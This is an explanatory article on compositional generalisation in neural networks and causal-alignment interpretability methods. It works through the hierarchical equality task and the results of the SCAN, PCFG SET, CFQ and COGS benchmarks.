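# Compositional generalisation in neural networks and the transfer of causal alignments to new inputs

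## Fitting the examples and learning the rule

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs agree with a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the network should follow, so agreement with the examples does not show which rule, if any, the network has learned. Researchers study this question in two ways. They measure compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each occurred in training, from outputs alone, by training a network on some combinations and counting its errors on others. In work on causal alignment, they pair parts of the network's internal activity with the steps of a small algorithm, then change those parts to test whether they play the role of those steps. "Alignment" here means matching a network to an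 algorithm, not aligning AI systems with human values.

### A task with sixteen inputs

Hierarchical equality is a task small enough to write out in full. The input is four items in two pairs. The correct answer is "yes" if the two pairs show the same relation, that is, if the items match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. So A, A, B, B gets a yes, as does A, B, C, D, while A, B, C, C gets a no. Psychologists have used versions of the task since Premack introduced one in 1983, because it calls for a judgement about relations between items whatever the items are. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and write the obvious solution as a circuit. Four binary inputs, A1 to A4, stand for the items. Two intermediate variables record whether each pair matches,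 and the output C compares them:

- B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

A circuit like this can serve as a high-level algorithm, which is a small causal model with named steps that a researcher proposes as a description of what a network computes.

Four binary inputs allow 2^4 = 16 different cases. Suppose that the training data cover twelve of them and leave out the four in which A3 and A4 are both 1. A network that answers all twelve correctly can still give either answer to each of the four missing cases, which makes 2^4 = 16 functions that fit the training data equally well. (That the two numbers coincide is an accident.) Hierarchical equality is one of these functions. Another comes from the same circuit with a different test for the second pair, "both items are 0" in place of "the items match":

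| A3, A4 | In the training data? | "The items match" | "Both items are 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

The two tests agree on all twelve training examples, so those examples contain no evidence against the substitute rule. In the four cases missing from training, the tests disagree, so B2 takes the wrong value, which flips C. A network with the substitute rule therefore scores 12 out of 12 in training and 0 out of 4 on the missing cases.

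The number of fitting functions grows fast with the number of inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions of seven binary inputs, which have 128 cases. Training on 64 of these leaves 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, that fit perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 cases. Networks do much better when the target function is simple. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple functions. The probability that random weights produce a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, measured by how well its table of outputs compresses. When they weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a much wider range, the networks still reached zero training error but made clearly more mistakes on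 the unseen cases of simple targets.

Such a bias helps only if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, which may not be true for the twelve examples. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, study this kind of case, where training covers one part of the possible inputs and testing covers another. They work partly with random feature models, simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. They prove that under certain conditions these models converge to the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, as earlier work had found for binary inputs.

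What would that preference do to the circuit? Write each input as x = +1 for a 0 and x = −1 for a 1. Two items match exactly when their product is +1, so the correct answer is x1·x2·x3·x4 (+1 for yes, −1 for no), a polynomial of degree four. In the twelve training cases x3 and x4 are never both −1, and there the product x3·x4 equals x3 + x4 − 1. The polynomial

x1·x2·(x3 + x4 − 1)

therefore fits every training example with degree three, and nothing of lower degree does. In the missing cases the bracket equals −3 where the product would equal +1, so the sign comes out wrong all four times. The lowest-degree solution is the "both items are 0" rule. Whether a given network follows this preference is an empirical matter: Pushkin and colleagues also find that when items can take more than two values and enter the network as plain integers, random feature models and Transformers (the architecture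 behind current language models) may not learn the lowest-degree solution.

### Two kinds of new example

To find out what a network has learned, researchers test it on examples that were not used in training. They usually divide one dataset at random into training data and test data. The test examples, also called held-out examples, are new to the network but come from the same source in the same proportions. An out-of-distribution example is of a kind that the training data did not contain. The four missing cases are out-of-distribution because no training example has a second pair of two 1s. Removing four cases at random would also leave sixteen fitting functions, but the chance of removing exactly these four is 1 in 1,820, and a single training example with that pair is enough to rule out "both items are 0". Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the data it is compared with.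 An input can be of a kind found in the training data and yet unlike anything in the data that a researcher used to find an alignment.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They distinguish this from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For instance, one skin-lesion classifier depended on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, and a model had to use the marks to do its best on those images. In hierarchical equality, the right rule fits the data perfectly, but the data do not single it out. If the data favour one wrong rule, identically trained models should show the same defects. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision,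 medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and similar details. Models with equal held-out scores then behaved differently on inputs designed to probe them.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every positive training example had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, and every negative example met neither condition, so counting the parentheses and checking the nesting gave identical answers. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an improper order, such as `)(`. One cluster of networks accepted these strings, consistent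 with counting, and another rejected them, consistent with checking the nesting. A small group of single-layer networks classified them by the first symbol alone. These networks cannot have used that rule on the familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the negative examples there.

Further training does not always make a model settle on one rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested language models every 2,000 training steps on turning statements into questions. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences were steady and similar across seeds. Accuracy on out-of-distribution sentences stabilised in some runs but fluctuated in others, where the model did not consistently apply either of two competing rules.

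A natural test for hierarchical equality is to introduce new items. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained networks on one vocabulary of items and tested them on another that shared no items with it. They point out that when the vocabularies overlap, a network can score well by memorising facts about particular items. Each item enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and the choice of vectors matters a great deal. With one-hot vectors, each item has a 1 in its own position and 0 in all the others. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. A new item's position held 0 throughout training, so the weights for that position keep their random starting values and the network's answer is unpredictable. Random vectors use every position, which removes this obstacle.

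With random vectors, a network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) learned hierarchical equality well enough to apply it to unseen items, but it needed more than 20,000 training examples to reach its best performance. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues also trained a network on simple equality, whether two items match, and wired it by hand to run the same comparison three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. This network beat chance on the hierarchical task before any training on it and came close to perfect within 2,000 examples. Testing on unseen items is a strict check against memorisation, but a less strict test of transfer to different kinds of input, because the new vectors come from the same kind of random source as the old ones.

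### Function and mechanism

Two networks can thus compute much the same function by different mechanisms. A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and its mechanism is the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output.

Those steps run through layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple non-linear operation and passes the results on; the results for a given input are the layer's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard write out a network for the binary task by hand, and its first layer contains these two activations:

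h1 = max(0, A1 − A2)
h2 = max(0, A2 − A1)

The activations h1 and h2 are both 0 if the first two items match, and one of them is 1 if the items differ, so together they represent B1. Two more activations represent B2 in the same way, and the later layers compare the results. Training seldom produces such a clear correspondence, so finding the counterpart of B1 in a trained network takes special methods.

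Knowing which function a network computes is not enough to infer its mechanism. On binary inputs, C equals 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a network could solve the task by counting the 1s. It could also compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, which gives the right answer in all sixteen cases without comparing the two items of a pair. These crossed comparisons can fail when there are more than two kinds of item. In the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer should be no. Both crossed comparisons find a mismatch, so the network would answer yes. Such inputs can therefore reveal a difference in mechanism that no test on the sixteen binary inputs could detect.

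Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) faced the same ambiguity in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They trained a three-layer network that solved hierarchical equality perfectly on held-out random vectors, and considered three algorithms for the task. The first works out the relation in each pair and compares the two relations. The second works out only the left pair's relation before the final step. The third stores only the identity of the first item and leaves everything else to the final step. All three always give the right answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore used interchange interventions, which put activations from one input into the network's run on another, and distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding which activations to swap.

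### Reliance

A model relies on a mechanism if that mechanism produces its answers when nobody intervenes, so containing the right information is not enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the binary task, with intermediate variables D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, just as B1 did. D2 computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. The circuit is always right and D1 always holds the correct value, but overwriting D1 does not change the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard's conditions for saying that part of a system represents something include that the part carries the information and that the system uses the information for the task. Of these two, D1 by itself meets only the first. The circuit as a whole is a less clear case. D1 and D2 are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so B2 can be recovered from them,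 and a suitable change of variables translates this circuit into the original one. Researchers in causal alignment disagree about how much translation of this sort a claim about a model's mechanism may use.

A network's reliance on a component can also vary with the input. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns of their parenthesis networks by making them all uniform. (Attention is the component by which a Transformer weights earlier symbols.) Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. Accuracy on out-of-distribution strings changed substantially, falling in some networks and rising in others, and the correlation between a network's change on familiar strings and its change on unfamiliar ones was only 0.24. They suspect that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If so, an experiment on familiar inputs can miss a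 component that the answers to new inputs depend on.

A trained network can be tested on whether it handles new inputs correctly and on whether the mechanism that researchers attribute to it still operates on those inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has solved hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she works through the steps B1, B2 and C, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, because she only has to apply the same comparison to the arrows. If she fails, her B2 represented at best sameness within some limited domain. The two tests can give different results. A network may get the arrows right by another method, or it may run the same comparison on them and still answer wrongly because it confused up with down beforehand.

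## Compositional generalisation and the benchmarks that measure it

The twelve training examples for hierarchical equality left out every input in which A3 and A4 are both 1. Some of the twelve have A3 = 1 and others have A4 = 1, so each part appears in training and only the combination is new. The four omitted inputs form a very small test of compositional generalisation. To build a larger test, a researcher decides what counts as a part, includes every part in the training data, and reserves some of the combinations for the test. Researchers call such a division into training and test examples a split.

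Four benchmarks published between 2017 and 2020, SCAN, PCFG SET, CFQ and COGS, apply this idea to tasks that resemble language. In each, a network reads one sequence of symbols and writes another, which has to match the correct sequence. Guessing gets almost no answers right in these tasks, whereas it gets half right in a yes-or-no task such as hierarchical equality. The original results come from fairly small networks trained from scratch on the benchmark's own data. Later models have raised many of the scores, and researchers disagree about what the scores show.

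### Five abilities under one name

The demand that networks generalise in this way goes back to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and called this connection systematicity. Someone who had only memorised sentences from a phrasebook could understand one without the other, so people must systematically work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) recount the argument by Fodor and other critics that neural networks are associative devices that cannot do this, and are therefore not plausible models of the mind.

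Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied with theoretical proposals and experiments. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed using tensor operations (multiplying a vector by a matrix is a simple case) to compute a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words by a fixed rule. Experiments did not settle whether trained networks behave systematically. Robert Hadley reviewed early models in 1994 and, according to *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), judged that none was as systematic as people are. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) cites two later studies that found systematic behaviour in networks trained on language.

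*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the disagreement to the word "compositional". In linguistics, the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. This rules nothing out unless one specifies the parts and the syntax, since one could otherwise treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. The paper therefore separates five abilities and proposes a test for each.

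Hupkes and colleagues define systematicity as the ability to recombine known parts and rules. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Their test uses pairs of words that both occur in training but never together. They add that any network that answers unseen inputs must be recombining something, so it is more useful to ask whether its parts and rules are the ones that generated the data. Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. It reflects the idea that a language has infinitely many sentences, which nobody can confirm by observation because every speaker's life is finite.

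Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't change the meaning of the whole expression. Localism means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, regardless of how those meanings were derived. Arithmetic is local because replacing (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) doesn't change the value. English is not always local. For example, Peter may believe one logical truth and doubt another, even though both are true in all circumstances. To test localism, a researcher has the network solve the innermost part of an input, replaces that part with the network's answer, and repeats this until nothing is left to solve. The researcher then compares the result with the network's answer to the original input.

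Overgeneralisation means applying a rule where the data contradict it, as when children say "goed" for "went". Such errors are evidence that the learner has picked up the rule. To test for overgeneralisation, researchers put a few exceptions in the training data and count how often the network applies the rule to them as it learns.

Only the tests for systematicity and productivity measure whether a network answers correctly on new combinations. The tests for substitutivity and localism compare the network's answers with each other, regardless of whether they are correct. Localism is the closest to a claim about mechanism because it concerns the intermediate results a network computes, but its test still measures only outputs.

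### Holding back lengths, words and phrases

Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, in which a network translates written commands into sequences of actions. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Here "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

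Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state at each step. One network encoded the command and another produced the actions. They compared 180 variants, training each from five random starting points, and focused on the best overall, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its state) with two layers of 200 units. It reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training commands in every main experiment, so a poor fit to the training data does not explain its failures on new commands.

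On a random split with 80% of the commands used for training, the LSTM translated 99.7% of the rest correctly. When trained on only 4% of the commands, it still translated about 93% correctly. The full test commands were new, but their halves had usually appeared in training. Even a training set with only 2% of the commands contained every simple command that appeared in the test, alone or as half of a longer command joined by "and" or "after". Each of these simple commands occurred eight times in training on average. A network can therefore do well on such a split by joining halves it was trained on.

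Lake and Baroni then split the commands more systematically, by the number of actions they require. In this length split, the training set contained every command that requires up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the rest, which require 24 to 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" belongs to the test set because it takes 25 actions, although every word in it is familiar. The LSTM's accuracy was 13.8%, and the best variant, which used attention, reached 20.8%. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce answers of the right length, accuracy rose to 23.6% for the LSTM and 60.2% for the best variant.

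Another split tests a new primitive, a verb that appears in training only as a bare command. The training set contained "jump" by itself and every command without "jump", such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The test set contained all the longer commands with "jump". The LSTM got 0.08% of them right, and no variant exceeded 1.2%. When "turn left" was the new command instead, accuracy was 90.0%. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs, where the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump".

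The network's representation of "jump" was far from those of the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Adding some longer "jump" commands to the training data, which a learner that had the rule would not need, raised accuracy gradually. The best variant reached 38.3% with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

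The high score on "turn left" did not come entirely from the rule either. In the run with median performance, all 45 errors were on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". In a small trial outside SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained a network to translate short English sentences into French and added 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", where "daxy" is an invented adjective. The network correctly translated one of eight other sentences with "daxy" and all eight with "tired", an adjective that had appeared in many different constructions.

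One may object that the "jump" split mainly shows how hard it is to learn a good vector for a word from a single context. This resembles the difficulty with one-hot vectors, where an unseen item enters the network through untrained weights. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) raise this point in *Rearranging the Familiar* and hold back combinations of well-practised words instead. Their main example is "around right". The command "walk around right" means turning right and walking, four times over:

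RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK RTURN WALK

A network could work this out from "walk right", "walk left" and "walk around left". Loula and colleagues tested the LSTM from the earlier study on four splits. In the results below, "verb" stands for jump, walk, run or look. The researchers left out the corresponding commands with "turn" because including them lowered accuracy. Each figure is the mean over five runs, with its standard deviation.

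| Phrase absent from training | Related commands in training | Accuracy on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% ± 0.5 |
| verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% ± 8.1 |
| verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% ± 17.7 |
| verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% ± 2.7 |

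The network could apply "around right" to a new verb but could not combine "around" and "right" on its own. The second row shows that length is not the only obstacle, since "walk right" is shorter than most of the commands the network had mastered. In a further experiment, the network needed to see "around right" with only one verb. After training on commands with "look around right", it was almost perfectly accurate on "jump around right". Here too accuracy improved gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 such commands and peaking at 512. Loula and colleagues interpret this as the network accumulating evidence for particular cases rather than working out the general rule, as a systematic learner would.

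### One task for all five abilities

Hupkes and colleagues designed PCFG SET so that they could run all five of their tests on one task. Each input names some operations on strings of symbols, and the network has to write the string that results. For example,

`echo remove_first D K , E F` gives `E F F`

The function `remove_first` discards the first of its two arguments, `D K`, and `echo` then repeats the last symbol of what remains. Functions can nest to any depth, which SCAN's grammar does not allow. The "PCFG" in the name stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building sequences in which each rule has a probability. Hupkes and colleagues tuned these probabilities until the inputs matched English sentences from a translation corpus in length and depth. They generated about 100,000 examples with strings drawn from 520 symbols, and they never repeated a string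 argument, which discourages memorisation.

They trained an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network (which processes neighbouring symbols in small windows) and a Transformer, three times each:

| Test | What it measures | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | correct answers | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | correct answers | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | correct answers | 30% | 31% | 50% |
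| Substitutivity, synonyms in similar contexts | matching answers | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym only in simple inputs | matching answers | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | matching answers | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | regular answers to exceptions, at the peak | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 3 percentage points on every test except overgeneralisation, where it was 4 to 7. Hupkes and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers without searching for better ones, and warn against drawing general conclusions about the three architectures from these scores.

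To test systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of functions, such as `swap repeat`, and removed from training every input in which the second function directly follows the first. Both functions in each pair still occurred in training, sometimes in the same input but apart. To test productivity, they trained networks on inputs with at most eight functions and tested them on inputs with at least nine. Longer inputs offer more chances for error, so they also compared these networks with others that had seen long examples in training. The networks without long examples did worse at almost every length and depth, so the difficulty of long inputs does not explain the whole drop in performance.

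The drop in performance on the systematicity test surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because the random split already seemed to require a good deal of recombination. They suggest that the networks learn larger units than those in the grammar. Given enough examples of `repeat copy`, a network may treat the pair as a single operation. It will then do well on a random split, where nearly all pairs appear in the training data, and badly on pairs that were left out of training.

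The localism results fit this explanation. In roughly half of the cases, a network gave a different answer when it solved an input step by step than when it solved it all at once. The most common errors arose when a step produced a string of more than five symbols, the maximum length of a string argument in the training data. A network may solve `reverse echo A B C D E` and yet fail on `reverse A B C D E E`, although the second is the first with `echo` already carried out. When Hupkes and colleagues applied single functions to longer and longer strings, the LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols in every run, while the other two networks coped with slightly longer strings. However, the localism test doesn't show conclusively how a network computes its answers, because the rewritten inputs are often outside the training distribution. A network might apply its functions one by one on ordinary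 inputs and still fail when it is given an intermediate result as an unusually long string.

To test substitutivity, Hupkes and colleagues gave four functions a second name, such as `swap_syn` for `swap`. When the new name replaced the old one in half of the training examples, the convolutional network and the Transformer almost always gave the same answer for both names. Agreement was lower when the new name occurred only in training inputs with a single function. Two answers can also match because both are correct. When at least one was wrong, even the Transformer's answers matched only 34% of the time, so it had not fully treated the names as equivalent.

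The exceptions in the last test were pairs of functions whose meaning changed when they occurred together. The input `echo remove_first A , B C` would normally give `B C C`, but in the training data its output was `A B C`. When the exceptions were very rare (0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer function in the pair), all three networks at first gave the regular answer to most of them, and the convolutional network and the Transformer then gradually learned the irregular one. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. The Transformer's 88% is its peak overgeneralisation at one frequency of exceptions. A higher figure is not necessarily better, because a good learner should end up with both the rule and the exceptions.

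### Choosing a split by measurement

In SCAN and PCFG SET, people choose which phrases or function pairs to hold out of training. Furrer and colleagues (2020) note in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* that the same architecture can score very differently on different SCAN splits, and that it is unclear which split is most relevant. Bastings and colleagues had argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring how much the combinations in training differ from those in the test, then searching for splits where the difference is greatest.

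Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions or CFQ, contains 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. The network has to translate each question into a query in SPARQL, a language for querying databases, which would retrieve the answer from a public database called Freebase. Placeholders such as M0 stand for names, so the network need not learn who anyone is. "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes

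`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. As a simplified example, suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". Two good test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", because they contain the same atoms in new compounds. Each atom should be about as frequent in the test set as in the training set, while the distribution of compounds should differ as much as possible. Without the condition on atoms, a model could score low just because the test contained many words that were rare in training.

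To compare two distributions, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. Let p_k be the share of compound k in the training data and q_k its share in the test data, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. Then

C_α = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

and the compound divergence is 1 − C_α. If the shares are identical, every term equals p_k, the terms add up to 1 and the divergence is 0. If no compound occurs in both sets, every term is 0 and the divergence is 1. Atom divergence has the same form, with the shares of atoms.

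Suppose there are only two compounds, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. With equal weighting (α = 0.5), each term is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.3. The coefficient is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the divergence is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

CFQ uses this equal weighting for atoms, where any mismatch in frequency is unwelcome. For compounds it uses α = 0.1, because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does. Calculating two cases with both weightings brings out the difference:

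| Shares in training | Shares in the test | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With α = 0.1, a compound adds little to the divergence if it is rare in training, but a lot if it is missing from training and common in the test. The measure is also asymmetric by design. Swapping the training and test shares in the bottom row, so that one compound occurs only in training, lowers the divergence from 0.46 to 0.07. In practice, Keysers and colleagues also reduce the weight of a compound that almost always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting it twice.

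A search procedure then builds the split, starting with two empty sets and adding one question at a time. It chooses each question to keep the divergences close to their targets, and sometimes removes questions it added earlier. Keysers and colleagues used this procedure to make three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, with an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. The training sets had about 96,000 questions and the test sets about 12,000. A random split has a compound divergence of 0, and splitting the same questions by length gives at most 0.18. Random samples of 20 questions from each side of one maximum-divergence split look much alike to a reader, unlike samples from a split by length.

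The CFQ experiments tested an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The method was also applied to SCAN. The figures are means over five repetitions, with 95% confidence intervals for CFQ.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% ± 0.3 | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 99.9% | 6.1% |
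| Transformer | 98.5% ± 0.2 | 17.9% ± 0.9 | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% ± 0.3 | 18.9% ± 1.4 | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because the models still exceeded 95% on a random split of CFQ after training on a tenth as many questions. Keysers and colleagues also built splits with intermediate values of compound divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020), a later study of the benchmark, reports the same relation for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

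Splits with almost the same divergence can still differ greatly in difficulty. The models scored between 29% and 37% on the first of the three maximum-divergence splits, about twice their averages over all three, so the other two must have been much harder. The errors on the first split were often omissions. For example, when a question asked which film producer's spouse had been both executive producer and editor of three films, the best model left the executive producer condition out of its query.

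Keysers and colleagues chose the models' settings, such as the learning rate, on a random split of CFQ. They advise others to do the same, because tuning on questions distributed like the test questions leaks information about the test. The score would then measure whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way, which is easier than generalising to combinations it was not tuned for.

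### New words and new structures

Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen for its divergence need not correspond to any difference that a linguist would recognise. In COGS they specify the differences one by one and make sure that the combinations in question never occur in training. The network translates an English sentence into a logical form, a notation that spells out who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes

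`cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`

which means that x_1 is a cat and that x_2 is an event of smiling with x_1 as the one who smiles. The numbers give the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from 0.

COGS has a training set of 24,155 examples, an ordinary test set of 3,000 sentences from the same grammar, and a generalisation set with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination. Unlike SCAN, which has a separate training set for each split, COGS tests all 21 kinds of generalisation after a single round of training.

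Eighteen of the 21 kinds of generalisation put a familiar word into a familiar structure in which it did not occur during training. Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation. For example, the training set contains "A hedgehog ate the cake", with the hedgehog as subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", with the hedgehog as object. Many other nouns appear as objects in training. When a case tests a particular word, the training set usually has only one example of that word in its original role.

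The other three kinds require structural generalisation, where the sentence structure is new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have three to twelve.

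Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, a bidirectional LSTM and a unidirectional LSTM, with five random seeds each. They repeated the experiment with 100 training examples in place of each single example. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary test | Generalisation set | Generalisation set, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% ± 6 | 63% |
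| LSTM, both directions | 99% | 16% ± 8 | 50% |
| LSTM, forwards only | 99% | 32% ± 6 | 54% |

No model averaged more than 2% on the three structural kinds of generalisation, and the additional examples made no difference. A model with perfect lexical generalisation and no structural generalisation would still average 86%, because 18 of the 21 kinds are lexical. Lexical generalisation was uneven. The Transformer was right 99% of the time when a verb that appeared only in the active voice in training was used in the passive, and 87% of the time when a common noun that appeared only as an object in training became the subject. When a common noun went from subject to object, it was right 31% of the time.

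On the deeply nested sentences, 90% of the errors were outputs that stopped too early, which resembles the failures on SCAN's length split. The models failed even at three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand, although most people could not follow twelve levels either.

Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly varied between seeds, but accuracy on the generalisation set varied a good deal, and accuracy on individual kinds of sentence varied even more. D'Amour and colleagues call this pattern underspecification. Hupkes and colleagues describe an earlier example, in which Liška and colleagues (2018) trained many recurrent networks of the same design to apply lookup tables one after another. Only a very small fraction learned to compose the tables.

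Kim and Linzen saw the largest variation when they made the Transformer about five times bigger. It scored 95% on the ordinary test and averaged 20% on the generalisation set, with a standard deviation of 26 points over five seeds. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide means at least one of the five networks scored above 40%, although all five had the same architecture and training sentences.

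## What a benchmark score shows about the rule learned

A benchmark score alone does not establish whether a network learned the rules of the language. If a trained network scores 35% on COGS, it gives many wrong answers, but the same architecture might have learned the rules under other training conditions, or the errors might come from something incidental, such as the output format. A network that scores 95% gets most answers right, but it may have met the "new" combinations elsewhere, or may follow a rule that works only on this test.

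### Low scores that better training raised

In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retrained Transformers on existing benchmarks and changed only settings that most researchers treat as routine. Their largest gain on COGS came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once results on ordinary held-out examples stop improving. Any reasonable model soon gets nearly all of those examples right, so accuracy on them does not indicate whether accuracy on new combinations is still rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, accuracy on the generalisation set rose from 35% to 65%.

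They reached 81% by also keeping the learning rate constant, turning off label smoothing (which discourages very confident predictions) and rescaling the vectors that enter the network. A Transformer adds a vector for each word to a vector for its position, so the relative size of the two matters. Scaling the position vectors down gave 80% on COGS, while leaving both unscaled gave 62%. Both versions scored 100% on ordinary held-out examples.

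| Test | Original Transformer | After longer training | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation set | 35% | 65% | 81% |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | not reported separately | 20% |

The best versions for PCFG SET were Universal Transformers with relative position embeddings. With the usual absolute embeddings, each position has its own vector, and a network can learn to stop writing at the positions where the training outputs stopped. With relative embeddings, attention between two symbols depends on the distance between them. Csordás and colleagues compared the two on SCAN by varying the maximum output length in the training data. The figures are medians over five runs.

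| Longest training output (actions) | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0% | 4% | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 31% | 61% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer, absolute positions | 2% | 5% | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| Universal Transformer, relative positions | 20% | 12% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

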